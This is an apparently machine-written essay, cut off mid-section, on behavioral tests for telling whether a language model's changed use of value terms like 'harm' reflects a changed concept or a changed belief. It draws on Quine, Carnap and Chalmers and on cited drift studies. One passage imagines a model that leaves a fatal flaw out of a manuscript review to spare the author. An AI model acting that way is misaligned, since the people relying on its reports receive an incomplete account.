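# Behavioral Tests for Telling Changed Value Concepts from Changed Value Beliefs in Language Models

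## What is the difference between a changed value concept and a changed value belief?

Language models often use value terms, which are words that evaluate, such as "harmful", "fair" or "honest". A model that moderates a forum sorts posts into harmful and harmless, one that helps a hiring manager may have to judge whether a procedure is fair, and a chat assistant turns down some requests because it classes them as dangerous. When a model's use of a value term changes, it is hard to tell from outside what kind of change has occurred. The term may now mean something different to the model, which is a changed concept, or it may mean the same thing while the model accepts a different claim about the world, which is a changed belief. Behavioral tests try to tell the two apart from a model's answers and actions, without examining its internal workings.

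Suppose an earlier version of a model denies the sentence "A truthful but harsh review harms its author," and a later version affirms it. The two versions are the same model before and after the training or context that changed its answers. The new answer has at least three possible explanations.

A model's concept of "harm" may have widened between versions. The earlier version applied the word only to injury, illness and material loss, and classed hurt feelings as unpleasant but harmless. The later version counts hurt feelings too. Both versions would give the same description of an author who opens a harsh review, has a bad evening, feels some anger and goes back to work on Monday, and they would differ only in whether they call this "harm".

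Alternatively, the model may have learned, from studies invented for this example, that harsh reviews cause lasting illness in the people who receive them. Its concept of harm is unchanged. The earlier version would also have agreed that anything causing lasting illness does harm, but it did not believe that harsh reviews cause lasting illness.

The model's answering policy may also have changed, so that it says or does something different although neither its concept nor its belief has changed. For example, after users complained, the developer may have trained the model to be cautious whenever reviews come up, and "yes, it harms the author" is the cautious answer.

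In all three histories, the first version answers "no" to the original question and the second answers "yes", so we cannot tell the histories apart by asking only that question, however many times we repeat it.

### Two ways to give up a sentence

The distinction comes from a philosophical dispute with W. V. Quine, who had argued that people may revise any statement in the light of experience, and that no boundary therefore separates statements true by meaning from statements true by fact. Grice and Strawson (1956), in *In Defense of a Dogma*, granted that a speaker may give up any sentence, but distinguished "merely admitting falsity" from "changing or dropping a concept". The same sentence can express something true in one sense and something false in another, so a person can stop accepting it without having learned anything new about its subject.

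Chalmers (2011) gives an example in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*. If "bachelor" changes from meaning an unmarried man to meaning a sociable man, people will stop accepting "All bachelors are unmarried", even though nobody will have discovered a married bachelor in the old sense.

In the review example, the model that has learned about the illness must admit that its earlier denial was false. The model whose word has widened need not, because what the earlier version meant by its denial may still be true. The later version could agree with that denial if someone spelled out the old sense: "No, a harsh review does not injure its author, make the author ill or cause the author any loss."

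Grice and Strawson tie the contrast to the everyday difference between not believing a speaker and not understanding him. If someone claims that a neighbor's three-year-old understands Russell's Theory of Types, a piece of advanced logic, the natural reply is disbelief. But if the child then explained the theory and answered questions on it, the doubter would have to accept the claim. Suppose someone else claims that the three-year-old is an adult, and insists that he means it literally and that the child is no freak of nature. The listener does not know what evidence to expect. Whatever the speaker shows him, he will at most say that he now sees what the speaker meant.

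The claim that harsh reviews make people ill expresses a belief about the facts, since medical records could settle it. But if someone says a review did harm while agreeing that it caused only one bad evening, a listener has reason to ask what they mean by "harm". This case is less clear than Grice and Strawson's "adult" example, because many competent English speakers do use "harm" for hurt feelings, so the listener would probably be less baffled. Grice and Strawson allow for such unclear cases. They accept that a change of verdict may come only partly from a change in meaning, and they concede that for some changes, perhaps in the sciences, it may be pointless to press the question. Quine's defenders dispute whether there is any principled line between a change in meaning and a change in belief.

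### Terms for describing a change

A clear case of a word is an example that competent users treat as an obvious instance or an obvious non-instance. For the word "harm", a broken arm is an obvious instance and a friendly greeting is an obvious non-instance. The harsh review is neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless, which is one reason a new verdict on it reveals so little.

A word's inferential role consists of the grounds on which a speaker applies it and the conclusions the speaker draws from applying it. For example, a model might say that a review did harm on the grounds that it led to tears or a hospital visit, and conclude that the reviewer owes the author an apology or that an editor should have stepped in.

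Credence is degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1. Suppose the model reads the studies and its credence that harsh reviews cause lasting illness rises from 0.02 to 0.9. Its credence in "A truthful but harsh review harms its author" rises too. In the model that now uses "harm" more broadly, credence in that sentence rises just as much, but credence in every claim about illness, sleep or lost earnings stays the same. Telling a changed belief from a changed concept therefore requires checking which other credences changed.

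### How a model comes to use a word differently

Fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, can shift evaluative answers fast. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned openly available Llama and Qwen models and asked them 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion at intervals during training. When one Llama model was trained on real conversations between users and a chatbot, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. When the same base model was trained on a synthetic set of task instructions instead, the probability of a neutral stance hardly changed and that of support for immigration rose by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues think the neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5, the chatbot in the conversations, which favored neutral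 answers close to refusals. If so, the drift looks more like trained caution than a changed view of immigration. But they scored only whether an answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral, and that score would be the same in either case.

Training can change a model's answers on topics that the training examples never mention. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They wrote each set of reactions from the standpoint of one belief about the self, such as being incapable. On questionnaire items about topics absent from the training, such as ways of coping or of explaining events, the models then chose the reply that fitted the belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. Models trained on the "incapable" reactions also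 answered "I don't know" to factual questions within their knowledge three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite reactions. So a tester who wants to know why a model changed its verdict on reviews also needs to check training examples on other topics.

A definition in the prompt can change how a model uses a word without any training. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told a Qwen model to interpret one word as if it were another, for example "letter" as "mouse", and then had it complete sentences like "The cat chased the tiny gray ...". Across 870 word pairs, the average probability of the redefined word rose from 0% to 59%, and that of the ordinary word fell from 18% to 2%. But a single later sentence that used "mouse" in the normal way made the ordinary word the preferred completion again.

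Developers already give models their own definitions of value terms. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a content classifier that OpenAI released in October 2025, the developer supplies a written policy along with each text to classify. In OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), Vinay Rao of ROOST, a partner organization, describes the design as "bring your own policies and definitions of harm". Two platforms that define harm differently can therefore get opposite verdicts from the same model on the same post without disagreeing about any fact.

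Long conversations also change models' answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, let them debate or read at length, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political issues after reading long texts. Geng and colleagues call these changes belief shifts, but they use "belief" to mean the answer a model gives or the action it picks, and they note that an underlying belief may differ from both. They would therefore count a model as having changed its beliefs even if it had only come to use "harmful" more broadly during the debate.

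Finally, a provider can replace the model. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared older and newer models as reviewers of the same research papers. With one sentence about calibration removed from the prompt, an earlier version of Anthropic's Claude Opus accepted 95% of the papers and a later one accepted 21%. The earlier and later versions of Google's Gemini accepted 92% and 29%. Rewording the instructions or changing the software around the model changed any one model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, so the prompt does not explain the gap. The newer models might have a stricter concept of an acceptable paper, believe that the papers contain more errors, or have learned to give lower marks, and acceptance rates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

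Users may not notice when a model is replaced. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes changes in how a provider delivers the same model from replacement by a different model, sometimes through a redirect from the old one. In both cases, an earlier audit no longer describes the model in use, and the audit result doesn't show this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The model had the same name both times, but during long conversations the balance between its harmful and helpful conduct had flipped. A successor may also have little in common with its predecessor beyond the name, in which case comparing them is more like comparing two speakers than one speaker before and after a change.

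### What a saved earlier version makes possible

Chalmers judges whether a speaker's concept has changed by asking what the speaker would have said about the case beforehand, given only a description of it. With people this is usually guesswork, because we can't question their earlier selves and they tend to remember their past views as closer to their present ones. With a language model, researchers can put the description to a version saved before the change.

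For the review, a tester would ask both versions whether it harms the author if its only effect is to upset them for an evening, and whether it harms the author if it causes lasting illness. If the earlier version answers "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, it had the narrow concept of harm. If the later version answers "yes" to both, its concept has probably widened. If the later version also answers "no" and then "yes", its concept looks unchanged, and the tester would then check whether it now believes that reviews cause illness. If it doesn't, trained caution becomes the likelier explanation.

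How hard it is to keep an earlier version of a model depends on what caused the change. If the cause was a long conversation or a definition in the prompt, the earlier version is the same model in a fresh conversation. During fine-tuning, a developer can save copies as training proceeds. Bhatia and colleagues saved one every 100 or 500 steps, which also narrows down when a change began. Keeping an earlier version is hardest for outsiders who can reach a model only through its provider. OpenAI states in *Deprecations* that it regularly retires older models, so a tester has to question them while they are still running. Saved answers help, but they cover only the questions the tester asked before the model was retired.

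A tester should also measure how often one version gives different answers to the same question. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that the same version's answers to repeated questions differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. A difference of that size between two versions could therefore occur without any change in concepts or beliefs.

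Three tests build on the comparison of versions:

- The clear-case test checks whether the model's verdicts on clear cases of a value term have shifted together with the inferences it draws from the term.
- The evidence test checks whether the change follows evidence, so that the new answer arrives with relevant facts and goes away when those facts turn out to be wrong.
- The paraphrase test checks whether the model accepts paraphrases of the old and the new usage as equivalent, for example "harms the author" and "injures the author or makes the author ill".

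### Why the diagnosis matters

A changed belief can be checked against the facts. If the studies on reviews and illness were faulty, a developer can show the model why, and the model should return to its earlier verdict. If the studies were sound, the model is right and the developer has learned something. Anthropic does not treat every departure from its own views as a defect. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company intends for its Claude models, expresses the hope that Claude's understanding of ethics will eventually exceed that of its makers.

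Facts can't correct a changed concept, because the two versions of the model already agree on them. The change affects how the model follows instructions. Anthropic's constitution, which has a crucial role in training, states that ethical terms used without further specification generally mean whatever they normally signify in that context. This is sensible and probably the only practical approach, but it leaves the model to supply the meaning. If the model's concept of "harm" has widened, the instruction "avoid harm" keeps its wording but rules out different things. When reviewing a manuscript, the model might leave out a fatal flaw because mentioning it would hurt the author. If asked whether it avoids harm, it would say yes, and by its own usage it would be correct.

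The wrong remedy can be ineffective or harmful. Medical evidence that harsh reviews are safe would not correct a model that never believed they caused illness. If a model had correctly learned that harsh reviews make people ill, retraining it to stop calling them harmful would teach it either to drop a true belief or to stop expressing it.

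## Is there a principled line between the two?

Sorting changes into changed concepts and changed beliefs assumes that meaning and fact contribute separately to whether a sentence is true. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, objects that nobody had drawn the boundary between analytic sentences, which are true by meaning alone, and synthetic sentences, whose truth also depends on fact. He grants that the two contributions look obviously separate, since "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if history had gone differently and also if "killed" meant "begat". This makes it seem that every truth can be divided into a part that depends on language and a part that depends on fact, and that in analytic sentences the factual part is empty.

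Quine spends much of "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" looking for a definition of "analytic" that isn't circular, and doesn't find one. A word's extension, the set of things it applies to, is not enough to fix its meaning. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to the same animals but mean different things. People appeal to necessity or semantic rules to explain what else sameness of meaning requires, but Quine argues that we understand these only if we already understand analyticity. Chalmers is not persuaded, because similar circles arise for causation, freedom and value, and few philosophers give up those notions. He thinks the paper owes its influence to a different argument, made in a few lines near the end.

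### Quine's argument from revision

The argument has four steps:

1. A sentence usually predicts nothing observable by itself. It does so only together with many other sentences that the speaker accepts.
2. When a prediction fails, something in the whole set must go, but logic does not dictate what. A speaker can therefore hold any sentence true "come what may" by adjusting enough of the others.
3. For the same reason, no sentence is immune to revision. Some theorists had proposed giving up even the law of excluded middle, on which either a statement or its negation is true, to simplify quantum mechanics.
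4. An analytic sentence was supposed to be one that speakers must keep whatever they experience, and a synthetic sentence one that some experience would force them to drop. Since no sentence fits either description, revisability gives no way to separate a change of meaning from a change of theory.

Suppose a speaker maintains that truthful reviews never harm their authors, and then meets an author who fell ill after reading one. The speaker can keep the sentence by blaming the illness on something else, which looks like a claim about causes, or by insisting that this sort of illness isn't harm, which looks like a new use of "harm". But both moves protect the sentence from an observation that seems to contradict it. Quine asks what difference in principle there is between giving up a law of logic and replacing Ptolemy's astronomy with Kepler's, and one could ask the same about these two moves.

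How much the argument proves depends on how we read the claims about keeping and dropping sentences. Chalmers takes them to be about what a speaker can rationally do. Topey (2018), in *Quinean Holism, Analyticity, and Diachronic Rational Norms*, thinks they are only about what a speaker can do without contradiction. He points out that Quine later allowed, in a book with J. S. Ullian, that holding on to a hypothesis sometimes "requires madness". On Topey's reading, the two claims are close to truisms, so rejecting them is hopeless. Grice and Strawson reply that speakers who give up an analytic sentence have changed its meaning, but on this reading their reply helps only if there is an independent way to tell when a meaning has changed.

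### Carnap's procedure

Rudolf Carnap, Quine's main target, proposed such a way four years later in *Meaning and synonymy in natural languages* (Carnap, 1955). He wanted a scientific procedure for finding out what a speaker means. To learn what a German speaker means by "Pferd", a linguist describes various possible objects, real or imagined, and asks whether the speaker would call each one a "Pferd". Describing an animal with a heart but no kidneys would distinguish Quine's two phrases, even if no such animal has ever lived.

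The answers reveal the word's intension, which Chalmers defines as a function from possible cases to extensions. A word's extension in a case is the set of things it applies to there, and a sentence's extension is "true" or "false". No linguist can ask about every possible case, but Carnap held that the speaker has a disposition to answer in each, and that these dispositions fix the intension. Two expressions are synonymous for a speaker if they have the same intension, and a sentence is analytic for a speaker if its intension gives "true" for every case.

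So an expression changes its meaning for a speaker between times t1 and t2 if and only if there is at least one possible case to which the speaker would apply it differently at the two times. Ordinary learning doesn't change how the speaker would apply the expression to any possible case. Someone who finds out that harsh reviews cause illness has changed her mind about which possible case is the actual one, but she would still give the same verdict on each case described in advance.

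Carnap added that the concept of intension applies even to a robot, and he took this to show that the concept is free of the psychological assumptions of older theories of meaning. A tester can therefore ask a language model to judge described cases without first deciding whether the model understands anything.

### Fred and the untidy bachelors

Chalmers applies the criterion to a man called Fred. At t1 Fred asserts "All bachelors are untidy." At t2 he receives evidence of a tidy, unmarried man of 25 and replies that the man isn't a bachelor, because bachelors must be over 30. Later he hears of a man of 35 with a spotless apartment and replies that this man isn't tidy, because his sock drawer is messy. Fred could go on like this indefinitely, so Quine was right that a speaker can keep accepting such a sentence.

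We can test whether Fred's concepts changed between t1 and t2 by comparing his judgments about a detailed possible case, c, in which there is a tidy, unmarried man of 25. At t2, Fred judges that "All bachelors are untidy" is true in c. We then ask what he would have judged at t1 if someone had described c to him before he had any reason to think it was real.

If Fred would already have called the sentence true in c, Chalmers calls the later judgment prefigured. In that case Fred never counted men under 30 as bachelors, so his concept was unusual all along and hasn't changed. If he would have called the sentence false in c, the later judgment is postfigured, and by Carnap's criterion the sentence has changed its meaning, probably because "bachelor" has. Chalmers's handout *Constructing the World, Chapter 7*, which presents a version of the story with tidy and untidy swapped, treats the postfigured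 history as more plausible.

In the sock drawer example, an investigator would have to ask Fred the same question about another possible case. If a word has changed meaning in this example, it is more likely to be "tidy". Fred's verdict on the whole sentence does not show which word changed, so the investigator would also have to ask him whether the man is a bachelor and whether the man's apartment is tidy.

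The wording of the question also matters. Saul Kripke argued that water is necessarily H2O, so if the oceans had contained some other liquid, XYZ, that liquid would not have been water. Someone who knows no chemistry can't give this verdict, even if she knows what "water" means. Chalmers avoids this problem by asking speakers to suppose that the oceans actually do contain XYZ, and then to say whether "water" refers to it. Speakers can plausibly say yes without knowing any chemistry. His criterion tracks the pattern of such answers, which he calls a primary intension.

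### The criterion from conditionalization

A full description of a possible world is too long for anyone to reason about, so Chalmers also offers a version that needs only credences and evidence. Let cr1(S) be a subject's credence in the sentence S at t1, and cr1(S|E) her credence in S at t1 on the supposition that E is true. Conditionalization is the rule that if she then learns E, and nothing else relevant, her new credence in S should be cr1(S|E).

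Bayesians, who treat belief as a matter of such credences, usually state the rule for propositions, which are the claims that sentences express. For a fully rational subject who learns the proposition e between t1 and t2, it requires that cr2(p) = cr1(p|e). Chalmers needs a rule for sentences, since the question is whether a sentence has kept its meaning. He assumes that a subject's credence in a sentence equals her credence in whatever proposition it expresses for her at that time. If S expresses p at both times, and E expresses e, then

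cr2(S) = cr2(p) = cr1(p|e) = cr1(S|E).

So for a fully rational subject whose sentence S keeps its content, cr2(S) = cr1(S|E). If these credences differ even though E covers all the relevant evidence, either the subject was not fully rational or the content of S has changed. The rule does not apply to sentences such as "It is raining now", whose content changes with the time of speaking.

To use invented numbers, Fred's credence in "All bachelors are untidy" is 0.9 at t1, but 0.02 conditional on there being a tidy, unmarried man of 25. At t2 he learns that there is such a man, so his credence ought to fall to 0.02, but it stays at 0.9. Fred has either made a mistake or come to mean something else. If his conditional credence had also been 0.9 at t1, he would have broken no rule, and there would be no sign of a new concept.

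Chalmers doesn't rely on exact values. It is enough that some credences are high and others low.

This counts fairly clearly against one half of Quine's argument. To show that speakers can rationally keep every sentence without changing its meaning, Quine would need cr(S|E) to never be low for any sentence S and any evidence E. Fred's credence of 0.02 is a counterexample, and so is almost any ordinary prediction that could fail.

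It is harder to settle whether every sentence is open to rational revision without a change of meaning. The handout uses Hilary Putnam's example of the sentence "All cats are animals" and the supposition that the furry creatures in our houses are remote-controlled robots from Mars. If we would reject the sentence on that supposition even before discovering it to be true, then rejecting it after the discovery would be ordinary learning, and the sentence was never analytic in a strong sense. If we would keep the sentence on the supposition but then reject it after the discovery, we would have changed the concept or reasoned badly. So for every sentence to be rationally revisable without a change of meaning, each would need some possible evidence that makes its conditional credence low. Chalmers concedes that this is not obviously false, and says only that the grounds for believing it are unclear.

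By this criterion, a mismatch indicates a changed concept if the subject is rational, but a match does not prove that the concept is the same. In Topey's example, "equilateral" comes to mean "equiangular". A rational speaker is certain that "In Euclidean geometry, all equilateral triangles are equiangular" both before and after the change, since the sentence is true on both meanings, so conditionalization holds even though the word's meaning has changed.

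### Mistakes and drifting descriptions

Carnap's original procedure accepts every answer as given. If someone miscalculates and is disposed to judge that 36 + 27 = 73 in all possible cases, the procedure counts that equation as analytic for her. Chalmers therefore asks what the speaker would say if she reasoned ideally. As a result, we can no longer determine meanings from behavior alone, because deciding what counts as ideal reasoning requires judging how people ought to reason. Chalmers accepts this consequence, and Quine's followers may have to accept it too. Topey notes that Quine denied having abandoned the norms of good reasoning.

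But idealization alone is not enough to diagnose Fred. A mismatch between 0.02 and 0.9 means either an error or a changed concept, and telling which requires separate evidence about his reasoning. One could point out the mismatch and see whether he withdraws his claim, or check whether he also clings to generalizations unrelated to bachelors. Neither check is conclusive, since a stubborn man can also change his concepts.

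Another difficulty is that the words in the descriptions can also change meaning. Suppose a speaker changes her verdict on a case described as "the author was upset for an evening". Her concept of harm may have widened, or "upset" may have come to suggest something worse. To rule out the second explanation, an investigator would have to test "upset" using further descriptions, whose words could also have drifted. Chalmers admits that the method gives only trivial results for the most basic vocabulary, because one can't test a word against a description that already contains it.

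Quine's later thesis of the indeterminacy of translation raises the same problem. In *Word and Object* (1960), he argued that a speaker's dispositions never settle what her words refer to, because more than one assignment of reference will always fit them. In his best-known example, a linguist hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, and the word could refer to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits. Chalmers reads this argument as partly a response to Carnap, whose procedure takes the meaning of the descriptive vocabulary for granted. Chalmers accepts a related point in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, a survey of theories of how thoughts get their content. He finds it hard to see how rational and inferential roles alone could determine content, because we can easily permute the contents of many of a thinker's representations without changing any of those roles.

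Indeterminacy of reference is less of a problem for a comparison over time than for a theory of meaning. An investigator who asks whether the meaning of "harm" has changed for a model doesn't have to establish what the word refers to in absolute terms. She can interpret the earlier and later answers in the same way and look for differences. She can't rule out that the references of the model's words have all shifted in a way that leaves every answer the same. But such a shift wouldn't affect anything the model says or does, so it probably shouldn't concern anyone testing behavior.

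The Bayesian version reduces the problem with descriptions, because learning E usually does not involve the sentence E. When Fred sees a tidy apartment, all that matters is that "there is a tidy apartment", as he used those words at t1, correctly describes what he later saw. This helps less when all the evidence arrives as text.

Ideal rationality also requires extensive conditional credences. Rupert (2016), in *Embodied Knowledge, Conceptual Change, and the A Priori*, observes that ordinary people have settled views on only a limited range of suppositions. When he first heard puzzles about personal identity over time, he felt that he had to choose how to apply the concept, and that the concept itself didn't determine the choice. If Fred had never thought about the age at which bachelorhood begins, he may have had no view at t1 with which his later judgment could agree or conflict. Taken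 literally, the criterion would then count his first firm opinion on the matter as a change of meaning, though he has arguably only formed a view where he had none.

### When a change of meaning is rational

Suppose Fred is fully rational and has changed what he means by "bachelor". Topey asks whether he was entitled to make that change. If Fred had kept accepting his sentence by making it mean that 1 + 1 = 2, he would surely have made a mistake somewhere. Topey concludes that choices about how to use words can be assessed as rational or irrational, and that a speaker's evidence bears on which meaning she ought to adopt.

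This affects what it is to suppose something. Let exp(S, p, X) be 1 if the sentence S ought to express the proposition p on evidence X, and 0 otherwise. If K is the evidence the speaker already has, her credence in S on the supposition of E could follow either of two rules, where the sum runs over the propositions that S might express:

- Present meaning: cr(S|E) = Σ exp(S, p, K) × cr(p|E)
- Updated meaning: cr(S|E) = Σ exp(S, p, K and E) × cr(p|E)

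A speaker who follows the rule of present meaning supposes that E is true and keeps using her words as she does now. If she follows the rule of updated meaning, she also asks what her words ought to mean if E were true.

Suppose a speaker uses "harm" only for injury, illness and loss, and let E be overwhelming evidence that everyone around her also uses it for hurt feelings. Her credence that a harsh review harms its author is 0.02 in the narrow sense, with or without E, and 0.95 in the wide sense. When she learns E, she sensibly adopts the wide sense, and her credence in "A harsh review harms its author" becomes 0.95. Under the rule of present meaning, her earlier credence in that sentence conditional on E was 0.02, and the mismatch reveals that her concept changed. Under the rule of updated meaning, it was already 0.95 because she foresaw that she would switch, so the credences match and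 Chalmers's criterion does not detect the change.

Topey argues for updated meaning with an example about vixens. He accepts "All vixens are foxes." If several thousand English speakers denied it in his presence, he would have to conclude that he had been using the words differently from everyone else, and he would come to reject the sentence. It would be strange if he had to reject it after getting this evidence but accept it when merely supposing he had got it. If Topey is right, either the evidence did not justify a new meaning and Fred was irrational, or it did, and a rational Fred would have anticipated the change, so his credences would match. Either way, there is no rational violation of conditionalization for a change of meaning to explain.

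Heck's *Chalmers on Analyticity and A Priority* raises a similar objection with one example. If a speaker learned that most people and dictionaries apply "bachelor" to any man who is not in an exclusive relationship, married or not, it would be rational for the speaker to reject "All bachelors are unmarried". It is also rational for the speaker now to give that sentence a low credence conditional on the word being used this way. The criterion classifies this as a case of constant meaning, even though the meaning the speaker attaches to "bachelor" would have changed.

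Chalmers can answer that reasons for changing what a word means are practical, while his criterion concerns only the rationality of belief. In work on verbal disputes that Topey cites, Chalmers agrees that there are real questions about what expressions ought to mean, but he thinks the answers depend on our purposes and values. Topey replies that this begs the question against Quine, who held that practical and theoretical grounds for belief can't be separated. That is a fair defense of Quine, but a reader who does separate these grounds has no reason to give up the criterion, and Topey himself says that his case for updated meaning is not conclusive.

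Chalmers can also insist on a word's present meaning. According to Rupert, Chalmers has told another critic, Laura Schroeter, that we apply the concept we actually have when we consider how things might turn out, and that if later experience would lead us to apply a different one, that is conceptual change. An investigator can build this into the question by asking, "As you use the word now, would a review that caused one bad evening harm its author?" This relies on the speaker's own sense of what counts as using a word in the same way. Quine would object to that, but people ask and answer such questions all the time.

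Heck reports that Chalmers accepts that speakers defer to others about the meanings of many words. Someone may know the definition of "bachelor" and still treat the community as the final authority on it, so what the word refers to when she uses it depends partly on how others use it. Chalmers says he would not defer in this way about his own use of "and". Heck thinks this leaves very few analytic sentences and calls the victory Pyrrhic. Deference is less of a problem for diagnosing change, since an investigator can leave evidence about how other people talk out of E and examine it separately.

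Heck's other example is more troubling for value terms. Noah Webster's dictionary of 1828 defined marriage as a legal union of a man and a woman for life. To learn whether the word has changed its meaning since then using Chalmers's method, we would ask what an ideally rational Webster would say if he knew everything that has happened. But we can't work out what Webster ought to say without first taking a position on moral, political and perhaps religious questions. Heck thinks the word has meant the institution of marriage all along, and that people have disagreed about what marriage is. Someone who thinks Webster's definition fixed the word's meaning will describe the same history as a change of meaning. "Fair" and "harmful" are probably more like "marriage" than like "bachelor", so anyone who appeals to ideal reasoning about them is likely to bring in their own ethical views.

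### Must it be irrationality or a new concept?

Chalmers's criterion offers two explanations for a violation. Rattan (2014), in *Epistemological Semantics beyond Irrationality and Conceptual Change*, thinks this choice is too narrow. He agrees with Chalmers that Quine's arguments do less lasting damage than many people suppose, but he denies that Chalmers has explained why. He thinks the error is the idea that a speaker's dispositions, suitably idealized, determine what she means. He argues that answering Quine requires a richer account of both concepts and the norms that govern belief.

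In separate work on incomplete understanding, Rattan argues that existing theories of concepts fail because they overlook how intellectual norms help determine which concept a person has. An example from Tyler Burge, which Heck retells, suggests how this could matter. A patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh, until his doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints. Burge holds that the patient already had the doctor's concept and had a false belief about arthritis, while Chalmers holds that he had a different concept, roughly that of whatever the experts call "arthritis". If Burge is right, a person can come to apply a word differently because he understands his own concept better, and it seems harsh to call his earlier self irrational.

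Rupert describes another way the choice could fail. Everyday experience with objects and people changes how readily we apply our concepts, mostly without our noticing. After enough of this, someone might lose confidence in a philosophical claim about causation or moral responsibility, even though no description of those experiences would have changed her mind beforehand. Her credences violate conditionalization, but Rupert thinks she hasn't reasoned badly or acquired a new concept. The case is uncomfortably similar to fine-tuning, which also changes how a system responds without giving it an argument.

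Chalmers can say that Rupert's subject has a new concept, just as he said about Schroeter's. Rupert replies that if every difference in what a person would infer from some piece of evidence makes a different concept, then hardly any two people share one, and each of us acquires new ones all the time without noticing. Chalmers doesn't require exact credences to match, which weakens this objection somewhat, since a drop from 0.9 to 0.85 would not count. But under Chalmers's definition, a single case in which the verdict flips from true to false is enough for a change of meaning, so changes of meaning are still very common. Calling all of them changes of concept is consistent, but it doesn't tell us which of them matter.

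Sometimes the strict verdict seems right. People who learn about general relativity and the geometry behind it often stop believing that parallel lines can never meet. If they were rational throughout, and would have kept the belief when merely supposing that the evidence was true, the criterion implies that their concept of a parallel line changed. Rupert asked around informally and found that people felt they had acquired a new concept, or at least that someone had introduced them to an alternative one.

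### How sharp a line does a tester need?

Defending analyticity against Quine requires a line that holds in principle, but finding out why a model's answers changed requires much less. A tester can recognize some changes as changes of concept and others as changes of belief while leaving many unclassified, just as we tell adults from children without knowing exactly when childhood ends. In the handout, Chalmers ultimately concedes that the Bayesian analysis has not grounded these notions in wholly independent terms, but he recommends it as an aid to diagnosis.

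Quine's challenge goes beyond the boundary being vague. Topey points out that a speaker's credences in sentences fit many pairings of meanings with beliefs, so even a long list of answers leaves more than one way to interpret the speaker.

Some of the choices are hard to defend, though. If a model has learned that harsh reviews cause illness, someone who describes its new verdict as a change in the meaning of "harm" must also reinterpret "illness", "cause" and the other words in which the model states what it has learned. This is possible in Quine's sense, but there is no good reason to do it. If the model has instead widened its concept of harm to cover hurt feelings, someone who calls this a new factual belief must find a fact that the model now accepts and previously denied.

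To use clear examples like these, a tester has to check at least that both versions of the model apply the words in the descriptions, such as "illness" and "upset", to the same things. The tester also needs some idea of how often the model reasons badly when nothing has changed. Neither requires a theory of ideal rationality, because the tester can compare the two versions' actual answers and, if the earlier version was saved, ask it for cr1(S|E) instead of guessing.

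Some changes, like the one in "marriage", fall between the two ends, and calling them a new concept or a new belief already means taking a side in the substantive dispute. Value terms probably produce many such changes. In these cases, a tester can report exactly which verdicts changed and which didn't, without deciding whether the concept or the belief changed.

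## Do verdicts on clear cases and inferences change together?

The clear-case test compares the earlier and later versions of a model on their verdicts about obvious cases of a value term and their judgments about inferences to or from the term. Both should shift, and for the same kinds of case, if the term has changed meaning, but neither should if the model has only learned something new about reviews.

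### Running the test

For the word "harm", a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Before the change, write short descriptions of obvious instances and non-instances. A broken arm, food poisoning and stolen savings are obvious instances. A friendly greeting is an obvious non-instance, and so is losing a casual game of chess and sulking for an hour. Several people should sort the descriptions, and the tester should keep only those on which they all agree.
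2. State every relevant effect in each description, and add that there were no others. Otherwise, a model that believes sulking leads to illness may read an illness into the case.
3. List inferences into the word, such as "It broke her arm, so it harmed her", and inferences out of it, such as "It harmed her, so there is a reason against it".
4. Put each item to both versions several times, in a fresh conversation each time.
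5. For each kind of effect, such as injury, loss or brief upset, compare the change in verdicts with the change in inferences.

The invented scores below are percentages of "yes" answers. One later version has widened its concept of harm to cover hurt feelings, while the other has learned that harsh reviews cause lasting illness.

| Item | Earlier version | Later version, changed concept | Later version, changed belief |
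|---|---|---|---|
| A truthful but harsh review harms its author | 4 | 91 | 90 |
| Verdicts: broken arm, food poisoning, stolen savings | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Verdicts: friendly greeting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Verdicts: lost at chess and sulked for an hour | 3 | 82 | 4 |
| "It broke her arm, so it harmed her" | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| "It only made her sulk for an hour, so it harmed her" | 5 | 85 | 6 |
| "It harmed her, so she suffered injury, illness or loss" | 94 | 17 | 93 |
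| "It harmed her, so there is a reason against it" | 96 | 71 | 96 |

When the concept changes, "yes" verdicts on the chess cases rise by 79 percentage points, and acceptance of the matching inference rises by 80. The model also stops inferring injury, illness or loss from harm, because it now applies "harm" to sulks. When the belief changes, only the answer about reviews moves by more than one percentage point.

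The tester has to leave out inferences such as "He gave her book a harsh review, so he harmed her". A model would start to accept this inference after either kind of change, because it depends both on what "harm" means and on what reviews do. The tester also keeps borderline cases, such as a review that spoils one evening, off the lists because a shift in them is harder to interpret.

A match between a verdict and an inference into the word is weak evidence. Asking whether an hour's sulk harmed someone is almost the same as asking whether "It only made her sulk for an hour, so it harmed her" is a good inference. A model that answers both alike shows little more than consistency. Inferences out of the word reveal more, because they concern what the model concludes from its verdict.

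### Why the two should move together

Part of the reason is consistency. Suppose the earlier version accepted that there is a reason against doing whatever harms someone, but denied that there was any reason against beating Ana at chess. If the later version counts losing as a harm to Ana, then to stay consistent it must either accept some reason, however slight, against beating her or stop inferring reasons from harm. In the invented scores, the model sometimes stops making that inference, and its acceptance rate falls from 96% to 71%.

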